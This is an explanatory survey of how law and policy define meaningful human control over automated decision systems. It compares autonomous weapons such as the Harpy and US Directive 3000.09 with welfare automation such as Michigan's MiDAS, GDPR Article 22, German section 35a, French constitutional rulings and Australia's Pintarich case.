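# Legal and policy definitions of meaningful human control over autonomous decision systems

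## What human control over an automated decision means

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough understanding, time and power over an automated system to be the ones who really make its consequential decisions. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, but the concern is older and wider. Since the 1970s, data protection laws have limited the decisions a computer may make about a person on its own. Under administrative law, officials should use their own judgement where a statute gives them a choice. The law of armed conflict places its duties on commanders and soldiers. Lawmakers in each field have worded the person's role differently, and the differences are substantive: one rule requires approval before anything happens, another requires supervision, and another requires only a hearing afterwards.

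### A missile and a benefits system

The Israeli Harpy is a missile that picks its target after launch. It flies over a wide area, searches for enemy radars and dives into one that meets its programmed criteria. The person who launches it believes there are radars in the area but does not know which of them it will hit. Paul Scharre's *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* contrasts it with an ordinary homing missile. A pilot who fires one at an aircraft beyond visual range never sees the target and cannot call the missile back. But the pilot has chosen that aircraft, or that group of aircraft, and times the shot so that nothing else is in view when the missile's seeker switches on. The two weapons differ in what the person has decided before launch, though their seekers may work in much the same way.

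The welfare example is the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which the state's unemployment agency used to find benefit fraud. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reconstructed its steps from court documents and interviews with lawyers. The system searched the records of employers and claimants and flagged people for possible fraud. It sent them questionnaires through an electronic mailbox that they may have had no reason to check, and gave them ten days to reply. A letter then told them they were charged with fraud. After a thirty-day appeal period, the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. The agency later acknowledged that most cases between 2013 and 2015 ran from start to finish without human review.

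In both examples there are five points at which a person could act.

| Point | The missile | The benefits system |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | Engineers and officers decide which radar signals count as a target | Officials and programmers decide which mismatch in the records counts as suspected fraud |
| Activating the system | A commander launches it towards a chosen area | The agency switches it on for a whole class of claims |
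| Approving a case | Nobody does, for the Harpy; makers of many newer loitering weapons advertise an operator who authorises each strike | Nobody did, in most MiDAS cases; a caseworker could read the file before the letter goes out |
| Stopping it | Possible only if the weapon has a working link and an abort command | An official can withdraw a charge, or suspend the whole programme, before anyone loses money |
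| Reviewing it afterwards | Investigators can establish what it hit | An appeal body can cancel the debt and order a refund |

The two cases differ most in the bottom row, because a refund undoes at least part of the harm, while an inquiry can't undo a strike. But even a refund can take years. In January 2024, Michigan's Court of Claims approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 falsely accused people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). This was more than eight years after the period when the system ran mostly without human involvement.

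### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually describe the person's position in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a machine takes in information, selects a response and acts. In Scharre's definitions, a machine with a human in the loop stops and waits for a person before it continues. With a human on the loop, it runs by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, it runs by itself and nobody can step in. By these definitions, the human is out of the loop when the Harpy chooses a target. The US Patriot missile defence system can have a human on the loop, because in one wartime mode it fires at incoming threats that fit its settings unless the crew intervenes.

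Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a clearer test based on what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop if no decision takes effect, and on the loop if the decision goes ahead anyway. A well-known scale of automation levels places a computer that acts "if the human approves" one step below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. If the human doesn't respond, the first computer does not act, but the second does.

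The test specifies a person's position in the decision process, but not whether that person controls anything. A caseworker who must click "approve" before each fraud letter goes out is in the loop even without reading any of the files, and Baum and Laux deny that such a person is overseeing the system at all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval in the loop as the strongest and slowest form of control, but one that decays into rubber-stamping when there are many cases to review. Part of the cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The European Union's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems stay aware of this bias, but how strong it is and what reduces it have to be tested experimentally.

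A person can have a switch to stop the system and still lack control over it. Scharre points out that the crew of an air defence battery may learn of a malfunction only after the system has fired at the wrong thing. In a working paper for the weapons talks in Geneva, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) (2019) set three conditions for real supervision: the operator must know what is going on, have enough time to intervene, and have a mechanism for doing so. An operator with a clear screen and an abort button, but only two seconds to act, does not meet the second condition.

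Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) illustrate this in *Humans in the Loop* with a lift. If the task is to move the car to the requested floor, no human has been in the loop since lift attendants disappeared, but if it includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. Similarly, the Harpy has no human in the loop for selecting targets, but it has a commander in the loop for the decision to attack at all. MiDAS charged people with fraud without human involvement, but the thirty days for appeal fell before any deductions. On a generous description, a person could therefore still have stepped in before the money was taken, though this ignores whether the people charged saw the notice in time.

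An agency or manufacturer can therefore often choose the label it prefers without saying anything false. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) is named for this practice, by analogy with greenwashing, and argues that "human in the loop" fits none of the deployed decision systems that now dominate. That seems too sweeping, since Baum and Laux show that the term can have an exact meaning. But the term does not imply that the person has adequate time, knowledge or authority, though people regularly read it that way.

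### Autonomous systems and decision support

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that the weapon strikes when sensor information matches a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The weapon does not need to use artificial intelligence, and a landmine meets the definition. The definition excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigation and missiles that only lock on to a target someone has already defined. It also excludes decision-support systems, which recommend or rank options while a person formally decides. States have been negotiating their own definition.

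Welfare agencies use both automated decision-making and decision support. MiDAS made the decision itself in most of its cases. British legislation of 2025 on benefit fraud provides for something closer to decision support. A check on bank accounts might flag a universal credit claimant who holds more than £16,000. According to the committee debate in Parallel Parliament's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill (Second sitting)*, the flag then goes to a human investigator because there can be good reasons for the balance, such as a compensation payment that does not count towards the limit.

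The distinction matters a great deal in law, but it is easy to rely on it too much. Crootof and colleagues object that a definition built around selecting and attacking targets ignores everyone who designs, trains or uses target-recommendation software, even though that software can also have lethal effects. They report a similar complaint about European data protection law, where a rule that covers only the last step may miss the automated steps that shaped it. In practice, human control depends on whether the person has information besides the recommendation. Scharre's pilot depends on a computer to find the aircraft, but also weighs its altitude, speed, identification signals and the wider situation. Without that information, the pilot would only be confirming a label. The British investigator is in the same position if the file contains only a flag.

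### The duties of an attacker

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, imposes three duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful or the civilian harm excessive.

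Each duty depends on facts at the place and time of the strike, and the person who launches a Harpy does not have those facts. The ICRC would therefore have the commander make the legal judgement earlier, when activating the weapon. The commander must then be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. This is feasible for a military radar with no civilians around, because such a radar is a military objective by nature and tends to remain one. But a civilian vehicle that soldiers have requisitioned to reach the front is a lawful target only while they are using it, and no target profile can capture that. A soldier may also become protected within seconds, by surrendering or by being too badly wounded to fight.

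The ICRC adds that a weapon's speed does not excuse an attacker from taking precautions. If the attacker could feasibly use another weapon that leaves time for a person to intervene, the law may require that weapon instead.

This reading comes from an organisation campaigning for a new treaty. States disagree about when an "attack" by such a weapon begins and how many limits follow from existing law. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, provides a firmer basis because it addresses some precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC takes those to be human beings, who remain accountable for the legal judgement whatever technical tasks they hand over.

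Article 36 of the same treaty also requires a state to determine much earlier, when it develops or acquires a weapon, whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can do this only if they can predict how the weapon will behave. The ICRC holds that the state must review the weapon again if its software keeps learning in a way that changes how the weapon selects or engages targets.

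### The duties of an official

Administrative law has no single text like the Geneva Conventions, and the details vary by country, but four requirements recur. One is lawful authority. *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025), from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal legislation, advises that a system that itself makes an administrative decision needs express authority in statute. The system's convenience is not enough to imply that authority.

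Another concerns discretion, an official's legal power to choose between several lawful outcomes. The same note warns that automation becomes riskier the more human cognition a decision requires, and gives discretion and evaluative judgement as the typical cases. A 2021 post on the legal blog barnoldlaw is stricter and rules out full automation of a discretionary function, because officials may use machines to help them but may not fetter their discretion or in effect abandon it. A single benefits case can include both routine checks and evaluative judgement. Checking a claimant's reported earnings against the employer's figures only requires comparing numbers, but deciding whether a claimant who got them wrong meant to deceive requires a judgement about the person. MiDAS issued accusations of fraud, which depend on that judgement.

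The person affected should also receive reasons and have a way to appeal. Without reasons, a claimant cannot tell whether the agency has misread a payslip or misapplied a rule, and so has little to put in an appeal. The Australian Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025) covers statements of reasons, review and remediation separately in its guidance to agencies. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells those who commission legislation to consider whether, when an official replaces the machine's decision with a new one, the claimant can challenge the new decision too, and before whom. In the United States, constitutional due process requires notice and an opportunity to be heard, and MiDAS appeared to provide both.

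### What the person is there for

A rule about human control needs a purpose before anyone can judge whether it works. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a lawmaker might want the human to play, including slowing a process down and protecting jobs. For weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini name three functions in *Filling the Empty Box*: a fail-safe against malfunction, a basis for attributing responsibility, and a guarantee that a moral agent makes decisions over people's lives, bodies and property. With small changes, these functions also apply to the benefits office. In both settings, the person is there to improve decisions, to answer for them, or to show respect for the people they affect.

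Whether human involvement improves decisions is an empirical question. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit in Michigan found that 93 percent of the system's unreviewed fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a human had reviewed. Human review probably helped, although cases were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and a process that gets 44 percent of its accusations wrong is still very bad. If accuracy is the aim, error rates should determine whether the rule requires human involvement or forbids it. The legal scholar Orly Lobel has argued for prohibiting human involvement where it would add error and bias.

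Responsibility requires a person with the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A person who lacks these becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who absorbs the blame and so protects the system and its makers. After a fatal collision involving the US destroyer McCain, the Navy charged the captain with homicide. He had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode without knowing that this removed several safeguards. Nobody who developed or deployed the system faced any known consequences.

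The argument from respect does not depend on accuracy. Its strong version holds that a machine that makes a grave decision about someone reduces that person to data, however good the decision is. A weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, values human involvement because it lets the affected person explain the circumstances, contest the finding and get an answer. Both versions have limits. Nobody's dignity is at stake when a defensive system shoots down an incoming rocket, and Amoroso and Tamburrini accept a human veto alone in that case, though their default for other weapons is that a human chooses the target.

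Suppose a benefits system makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers who check it. If the purpose of human control is accuracy, that is a reason not to keep the caseworkers. If the purpose is responsibility, the agency needs a named official who can change the system or shut it down, even if that official never opens an individual file. If the purpose is respect, a person should talk with anyone whose wages the agency plans to take, even if this leads to some additional errors. The agency can choose whichever of these is cheapest if the statute requires only "human involvement".

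## The first laws against decisions made by machine alone, 1978 to 2018

European legislators have been trying to find more precise wording than "human involvement" since 1978, when France made it unlawful to base certain decisions about people solely on a computer's output. This was thirty-six years before states began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva. The European Union extended the idea to all its members in 1995 and rewrote it in 2016. Each version would apply differently to a benefits system like Michigan's MiDAS.

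### France, 1978

Article 2 of the French law contains two prohibitions that differ by one word. In the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), a court decision that involves judging someone's conduct may not be based on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. An administrative or private decision of that kind may not be based *solely* on such processing. On the natural reading, a French judge could not use a computed personality profile at all, but a welfare office or a bank could use one if something else also supported the decision.

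Neither prohibition had exceptions, and both applied without anyone having to invoke them. Article 3 also gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when an organisation relied on the results against them.

The law also required human control before a system ran. To process personal information automatically, a public body generally needed a formal regulation. It first had to obtain a reasoned opinion from a new commission, the CNIL. If the opinion was unfavourable, the government could go ahead only with the agreement of the Council of State, which advises it on legislation and is the highest administrative court. If the commission did not answer within two months, a period its president could extend once, its silence counted as approval. Private organisations only had to file a declaration. The law dates from 6 January 1978, but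 CNIL's *1er rapport annuel* (1980) covers the period from 5 December of that year.

MiDAS might have fallen outside Article 2. An accusation of fraud is a judgement about conduct, but a mismatch between two records is not obviously a "profile" of anyone. The prohibition would have applied if the agency had scored claimants on how dishonest they were likely to be. Article 2 therefore covered one kind of computing rather than every decision made without a person. Claimants would still have had Article 3, and the agency would have needed the commission's opinion before switching the system on, which might have done more good than either article.

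### The directive of 1995

Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive, as Better Regulation reproduces it, required each member state to grant every person, in its own law, a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right covered decisions that produced legal effects or significantly affected the person, and that rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects", such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct.

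This was broader than the French text in some ways and weaker in others. It covered conduct and reliability, which are close to what a fraud system assesses, so MiDAS would fit it more easily. But where the French text had a prohibition, this one had a "right", which a state could enact as either a ban or an entitlement to object. It also made an exception for automated decisions that formed part of making or performing a contract, provided the person got what they asked for or had suitable safeguards. A bank could therefore let a computer approve a loan on its own, but had to provide safeguards if the computer refused one.

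The article probably added less protection in the public sector than in the private sector, at least in countries whose administrative law already allowed broad appeals against official decisions. A rejected loan applicant usually had no comparable right of appeal.

### Article 22, word by word

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in April 2016, replaced the directive and has applied directly across the EU since 25 May 2018. Its Article 22, headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The article now covers profiling as only one example of such processing. A speeding fine issued purely on camera evidence is an automated decision even though nobody has profiled the driver, and the same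 is true of a fraud finding based on mismatched records.

Read literally, "solely" would let an agency avoid the rule by having an employee press a key. The EU's national regulators tried to prevent this in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018). Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles with no actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the person carrying it out must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

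The Working Party's wording requires a reviewer to have both authority and competence. It rules out a junior caseworker who sees that a fraud finding is wrong but has no power to withdraw it, and a manager who has that power but does not know how the system reached the finding. However, it sets no minimum time per case and no way of measuring influence, so it does not settle whether a competent caseworker who approves two hundred files a day without properly examining them counts as a reviewer. A regulator could argue that such a person has no "actual influence", but would need records of how often caseworkers depart from the machine's output, and why. A member of the French Assemblée nationale raised the same worry about token review in a written question to the government about confirming that human intervention must be real and not only formal.

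The guidelines leave much decision support outside Article 22. If a person uses a computer-generated profile to decide whether to grant a loan, the decision is not solely automated, provided the person's assessment is meaningful. Article 22 would therefore cover a decision by the British benefits investigator from the previous section if they simply passed on the flag, but not if they checked why the claimant's bank balance was high.

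The requirement of significant effects is easier to apply to welfare. The Working Party counts granting or denying child or housing benefit as a legal effect, along with cancelling a contract or refusing someone entry to a country. MiDAS took money from people's wages, which clearly meets the requirement. Private cases are harder. The Working Party reads the word "similarly", which was absent in 1995, to mean that other effects must be about as serious as legal ones. Automatic refusal of online credit qualifies. Most targeted advertising does not, although repeatedly advertising high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty might.

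Article 22 makes exceptions for solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law that lays down suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The necessity test is supposed to be strict, so an organisation cannot rely on it if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. Yet the Working Party accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need a fully automated sift to produce a shortlist. This concession is generous, because large numbers of cases are what tempt organisations to remove the person.

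A benefits agency would rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. Recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a use that legislation might authorise. EU legislators therefore expected some states to permit programmes like MiDAS, if they also enacted safeguards.

For decisions based on a contract or consent, the article requires at least that the person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, it requires only "suitable measures". The Working Party sensibly applies the same minimum to all three grounds, but an agency's lawyer could point out that the article does not. If the decision uses sensitive information, such as health data, the organisation also needs either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

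Article 22 does not apply if a caseworker really considers the file before the decision, whereas under its exceptions a person need only become involved afterwards, if someone asks. Michigan could have said that its thirty-day appeal period provided this. The Working Party would have wanted a reviewer who looks at all the relevant data, including whatever the claimant adds, and a simple way to reach that reviewer. It suggests providing a link to the appeals process and a named contact when the decision arrives, a standard that Michigan's electronic mailbox falls well short of.

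### A ban or a right to object

If Article 22 is a right that individuals must invoke, an agency may fully automate decisions about anyone who does not object, whereas a ban would require the agency to qualify for one of the exceptions before making any such decision. The two readings would have had very different results in Michigan, where many people did not know there was anything to object to.

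The wording favours the first reading. The article uses the word "right", it sits in the chapter on individual rights, and another provision lists it among the rights that people exercise. By contrast, a directive on police and criminal justice data, adopted on the same day as the GDPR, requires member states to *prohibit* solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless the law authorises them.

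The Working Party nevertheless reads Article 22 as a general prohibition. It points out that the same chapter includes duties that organisations must fulfil without being asked, such as the duty to inform people. Under Recital 71, automated decisions "should be allowed" in the listed cases, which suggests they are not allowed otherwise. The Working Party also argues that the exception for consent would make no sense if the article were a right to object, because nobody can both consent to something and object to it. This last argument seems weak, since consent could work as a waiver of the right.

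Its better argument concerns the exceptions. If Article 22 is a prohibition, the contract exception lets an organisation start with an automated decision. If the article only let people object and get a human decision-maker, the exception would take away almost nothing, because people under it can still demand human intervention. The prohibition reading is probably better for this reason, and because a protection against invisible processing does little if people must first notice the processing. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and the EU's Court of Justice did not rule on Article 22 until 2023. The article remains in force in the EU, while the United Kingdom has replaced its own version with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

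### Germany's line at discretion

The GDPR lets national law authorise automated decisions of any kind, with safeguards. German legislators limited automation by type of decision. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the case involves neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of appreciation (*Beurteilungsspielraum*).

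An official has *Ermessen*, or discretion, when the law says, for example, that the authority "may" reduce a penalty. *Beurteilungsspielraum* concerns the earlier step of applying a vague legal term to the facts, where the courts will only partly re-examine the official's answer. The usual example is the marking of a state examination. A decision can be automated only if it involves neither and has a legal basis, so an agency can't automate a discretionary decision by promising a good appeals process.

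The reasoning for this division of labour is familiar from the rules on officials' duties. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's *Germany* (2026) describes automation as freeing civil servants for atypical cases and tasks that need judgement and empathy, so that their work becomes more like that of a "process manager".

German social law has its own provision on automation, so section 35a may not govern benefits directly. Birner's *Verwaltungsautomatisierung nach dem Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Besteuerungsverfahrens* covers both, along with a third provision for taxes. If an agency subject to section 35a ran a system like MiDAS, it could automate a demand for repayment if the statute fixed the amount and required the agency to collect it. It could not automate a decision to waive the debt for hardship or to choose the size of a fine.

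Whether someone intended to deceive is a question of fact, even when answering it takes judgement, and a German court can normally review such questions in full. The agency could therefore argue that an automated finding of intent involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Section 35a would then prevent full automation of the choice of penalty but not of the finding of guilt. Legislators who wanted to keep machines out of such findings would need a separate rule.

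Section 35a is also an ordinary statute. It binds agencies, but parliament can make an exception in another statute whenever it likes.

### The French Constitutional Council on self-learning systems

In 1978, France prohibited administrative decisions based solely on a computed profile. Forty years later, a bill to align that law with the GDPR allowed authorities to base individual decisions on an algorithm alone, as long as it used no sensitive data, an administrative appeal was available and the person received information about the algorithm. The 1978 rule for courts remained, and *Amendement No CL104* (Forteza, 2018), which the parliamentary committee adopted, restated it for criminal justice data in words close to those of 1978.

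Opponents took the bill to the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation before it comes into force. They argued that an authority relying on an algorithm would give up its power to assess individual situations. They also objected that a self-learning algorithm might revise its own rules, so officials would no longer know which rules they had applied.

In June 2018 the Council upheld the provision but narrowed it greatly by adding conditions. The authority must set the rules and criteria in advance, state in each decision that it rests on an algorithm, and explain the algorithm's main features to anyone affected who asks. If it cannot explain them without revealing a protected secret, it may not base a decision solely on the algorithm. When someone appeals, the authority must decide again without relying solely on the algorithm. A judge can demand details of how the algorithm works.

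The Council also held that the authority must have enough mastery of the system, and of changes to it, to explain to the person "in detail and in an intelligible form" how the system handled their case. The Council concluded that an authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. This excludes a model that keeps changing while it processes claims, but not one that learns from past cases if officials approve each new version before using it. For a complex model, the duty to explain may be the stricter limit, because officials may not be able to explain it in enough detail.

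MiDAS would have easily met the rule on self-learning if its matching criteria stayed fixed, but its letters would have had to disclose the algorithm, and an official hearing an appeal could not have settled it by running the same check again. A disability benefit that depended on health data could not have been fully automated. But none of these conditions would have required a person to look at the file before MiDAS sent an accusation. The French rules of 2018 give the claimant a human decision on appeal, while section 35a excludes some decisions from full automation from the start.

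### Whether a machine's letter is a decision

All these rules apply to "decisions", but Article 22 of the GDPR does not define the word. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, three Australian judges disagreed about what the word means.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest, which it had discretion to do. A tax officer keyed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system generated and sent a letter that the officer had not read. According to the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The office later told him that the letter was a mistake, and in 2016 it waived only part of the interest. Pintarich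 argued that the office had already used its discretion in 2014 and could not do so again.

*Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (AUSPUBLAW, 2018) recounts that Pintarich lost before a single judge, who found no sign of the deliberation that a decision on the interest required. On appeal, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three Federal Court of Australia judges accepted his reading of the letter, but two still ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest and wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much.

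Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process but thought this was becoming "an artefact of the past", because government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the letter arose from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. Otherwise an agency could disown what it had put in writing by giving evidence about its officer's state of mind. The majority admitted that the outcome might seem unfair but thought the situation would rarely arise. Kerr doubted that, given how closely human and automated work now depend on each other.

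The process in this case was only partly automated. An officer was dealing with the file, and the computer only assembled a letter from his entries. The majority also said their test was a general statement that might not suit every issue. The test has odd results when applied to MiDAS, though. Where no human looked at a case, nobody at the agency reached a conclusion, so there may have been no decision to accuse the claimant of fraud. This could help a claimant who argues that the agency has nothing to enforce, but it could equally help an agency that wants to withdraw a letter clearing someone. A court might also be unsure whether there is a decision to review. Under Kerr's test, the letter would count as a decision in all these situations, and the claimant could challenge it or rely on it without knowing what happened inside the agency.

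The majority's definition would also leave Article 22 with nothing to forbid if European law adopted it, because a decision based solely on automated processing would be a contradiction in terms. Legislators can avoid the problem by providing that a computer's output counts as the agency's decision, as Australia's business names legislation already did. No such provision applied in Pintarich. On 17 October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because, according to The Tax Institute (2018), the appeal had too little prospect of success.

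## How militaries wrote human judgement into their own rules, 2012 to 2024

The first written rules on autonomous weapons were a defence ministry's instructions to its own staff, so unlike Article 22 and section 35a, they gave nobody a way to challenge unlawful treatment in court. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. It was the first policy on fully autonomous weapons that any country had announced, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). The Pentagon revised it in January 2023, and the White House ordered another review in 2026. Britain, China and France wrote their own definitions, with quite different boundaries.

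### The American standard

Under the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let the people who command and operate them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The 2023 version keeps this phrase. Because this is a design requirement, a weapon complies if it allows people to exercise that judgement. A separate clause requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to take appropriate care and to follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. Neither clause specifies the step at which a person must decide, and neither version's glossary defines "appropriate".

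The directive binds only the Department of Defense, which includes the armed services, the regional and functional commands and the defence agencies. It does not bind the CIA or allied armies, and it affects manufacturers only through what the department agrees to buy. A deputy secretary of defense approved each version, and a successor can replace it without approval from Congress.

The Pentagon's policy does not apply to mines, although a landmine meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. It also excludes unarmed platforms, munitions that an operator guides by hand, and cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, who directed the office responsible for the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already govern cyber systems.

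### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies a weapon as autonomous if it can choose its targets and attack them with no more input from anyone after activation. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can intervene and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, a role known as being "on the loop". A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

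The last definition expressly includes missiles that lock on after launch, if the crew's tactics and procedures maximise the chance that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The pilot in Paul Scharre's homing missile example does exactly this. The example fits because Scharre also helped write the definition: he led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023). The missile therefore counts as semi-autonomous partly because of how pilots use it, since a badly timed shot could leave the seeker to choose between several aircraft.

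The Harpy's operator selects only a type of target, enemy radars, within an area. Under the 2023 glossary, a "specific target group" means something like a particular formation of tanks, not a general class or a particular model of tank. The Harpy is therefore autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) reaches the same conclusion but qualifies it with "arguably".

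In a harder case from the same article, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. An officer selected the formation, but the drones would now have to work out which tanks belonged to it, and that looks a lot like selecting targets.

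The definitions also apply different tests. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets by itself, but semi-autonomous if the military *intends* it to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Some weapons meet both descriptions. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises, but Just Security reports that the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If so, the drone is semi-autonomous in practice, and a change of operating procedure might make it autonomous. To prevent commanders from making such changes informally, the directive forbids them to use or modify an exempt weapon in a non-exempt way without specific approval.

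### The senior review

An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions needs approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman must approve it.

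At the first stage, these officials must verify that the design allows appropriate levels of human judgement. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for more input. The design and the plans for using the weapon must account for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target. The officials also need plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. At the second stage, they must verify that tests covered realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and showed that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need adequate training and an interface they can understand, and lawyers must have completed a full review.

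The limits on area, the check on risks to non-targets and the reprogramming test were new in 2023. The limits on time and area probably support human judgement more than the phrase itself does, because they restrict the weapon to a period and an area that a commander could have considered before launch.

Four groups of weapons can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously;
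- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against sudden or mass attacks, provided the targets are equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on deployment, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means against equipment, such as some forms of jamming.

Exempt weapons must still meet the judgement standard. The 2023 revision also added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and removed a condition on semi-autonomous weapons aboard uncrewed platforms. In 2012 these weapons were exempt only if they would not start choosing new targets after losing contact with the operator. A weapon designed to choose new targets after losing contact would presumably count as having an autonomous mode and still need approval, but the 2012 text covered this case explicitly,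 which matters because enemies often jam radio links.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 waiver could not cover the legal review. The new text omits that restriction, but the deputy secretary cannot waive its separate instruction to the armed services to carry out legal reviews. The judgement standard also still applies under a waiver, although the waiver removes the procedure senior officials use to check compliance with that standard.

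Neither version bans any class of weapon. A weapon that picks out individual people must go through the senior review, but the reviewers can approve it. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, saw in the directive a presumption that the United States would develop and use autonomous weapons. That seems a fair reading of a document that tells commanders how to use them. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the revised directive an inadequate response to the risks. Experts who supported the revision told Breaking Defense (2023) that a flow chart and a new working group had turned an amorphous review into a procedure that officials could follow, without adding major limits.

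### Why "judgment" and not "control"

The US government has defended the vagueness of "appropriate" as deliberate. In a 2016 statement that Just Security describes, its mission to the United Nations said that the right level of human judgement depends on the environment where a weapon operates.

American diplomats in Geneva also gave a good reason for preferring "judgment" to "control". An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike has complete control of the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement. The same is true of the caseworker who approves fraud letters without reading them. Conversely, a commander who thinks hard about the target, area and timing before launching a missile that nobody can recall exercises judgement but has no control after launch.

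The argument shows that control is not enough, but judgement without control may not be enough either. A decision that was sound at launch may be wrong twenty minutes later, and without control nobody can act on the new information. The directive itself relies on control in places. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if the operator keeps control over the choice of target, and operators of every covered weapon need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

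### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

At talks in Geneva in 2017, British officials supported a very high threshold for autonomy. According to the disarmament monitors Reaching Critical Will, they backed a definition of an autonomous system as one that can understand a high level of intent and choose a course of action to bring about a desired state. Norway described an autonomous weapon as one that can search for, identify and engage targets with lethal force without human intervention. A Harpy meets the Norwegian description but not the British one, because its seeker compares radar signals with a stored list and does not understand anyone's intent.

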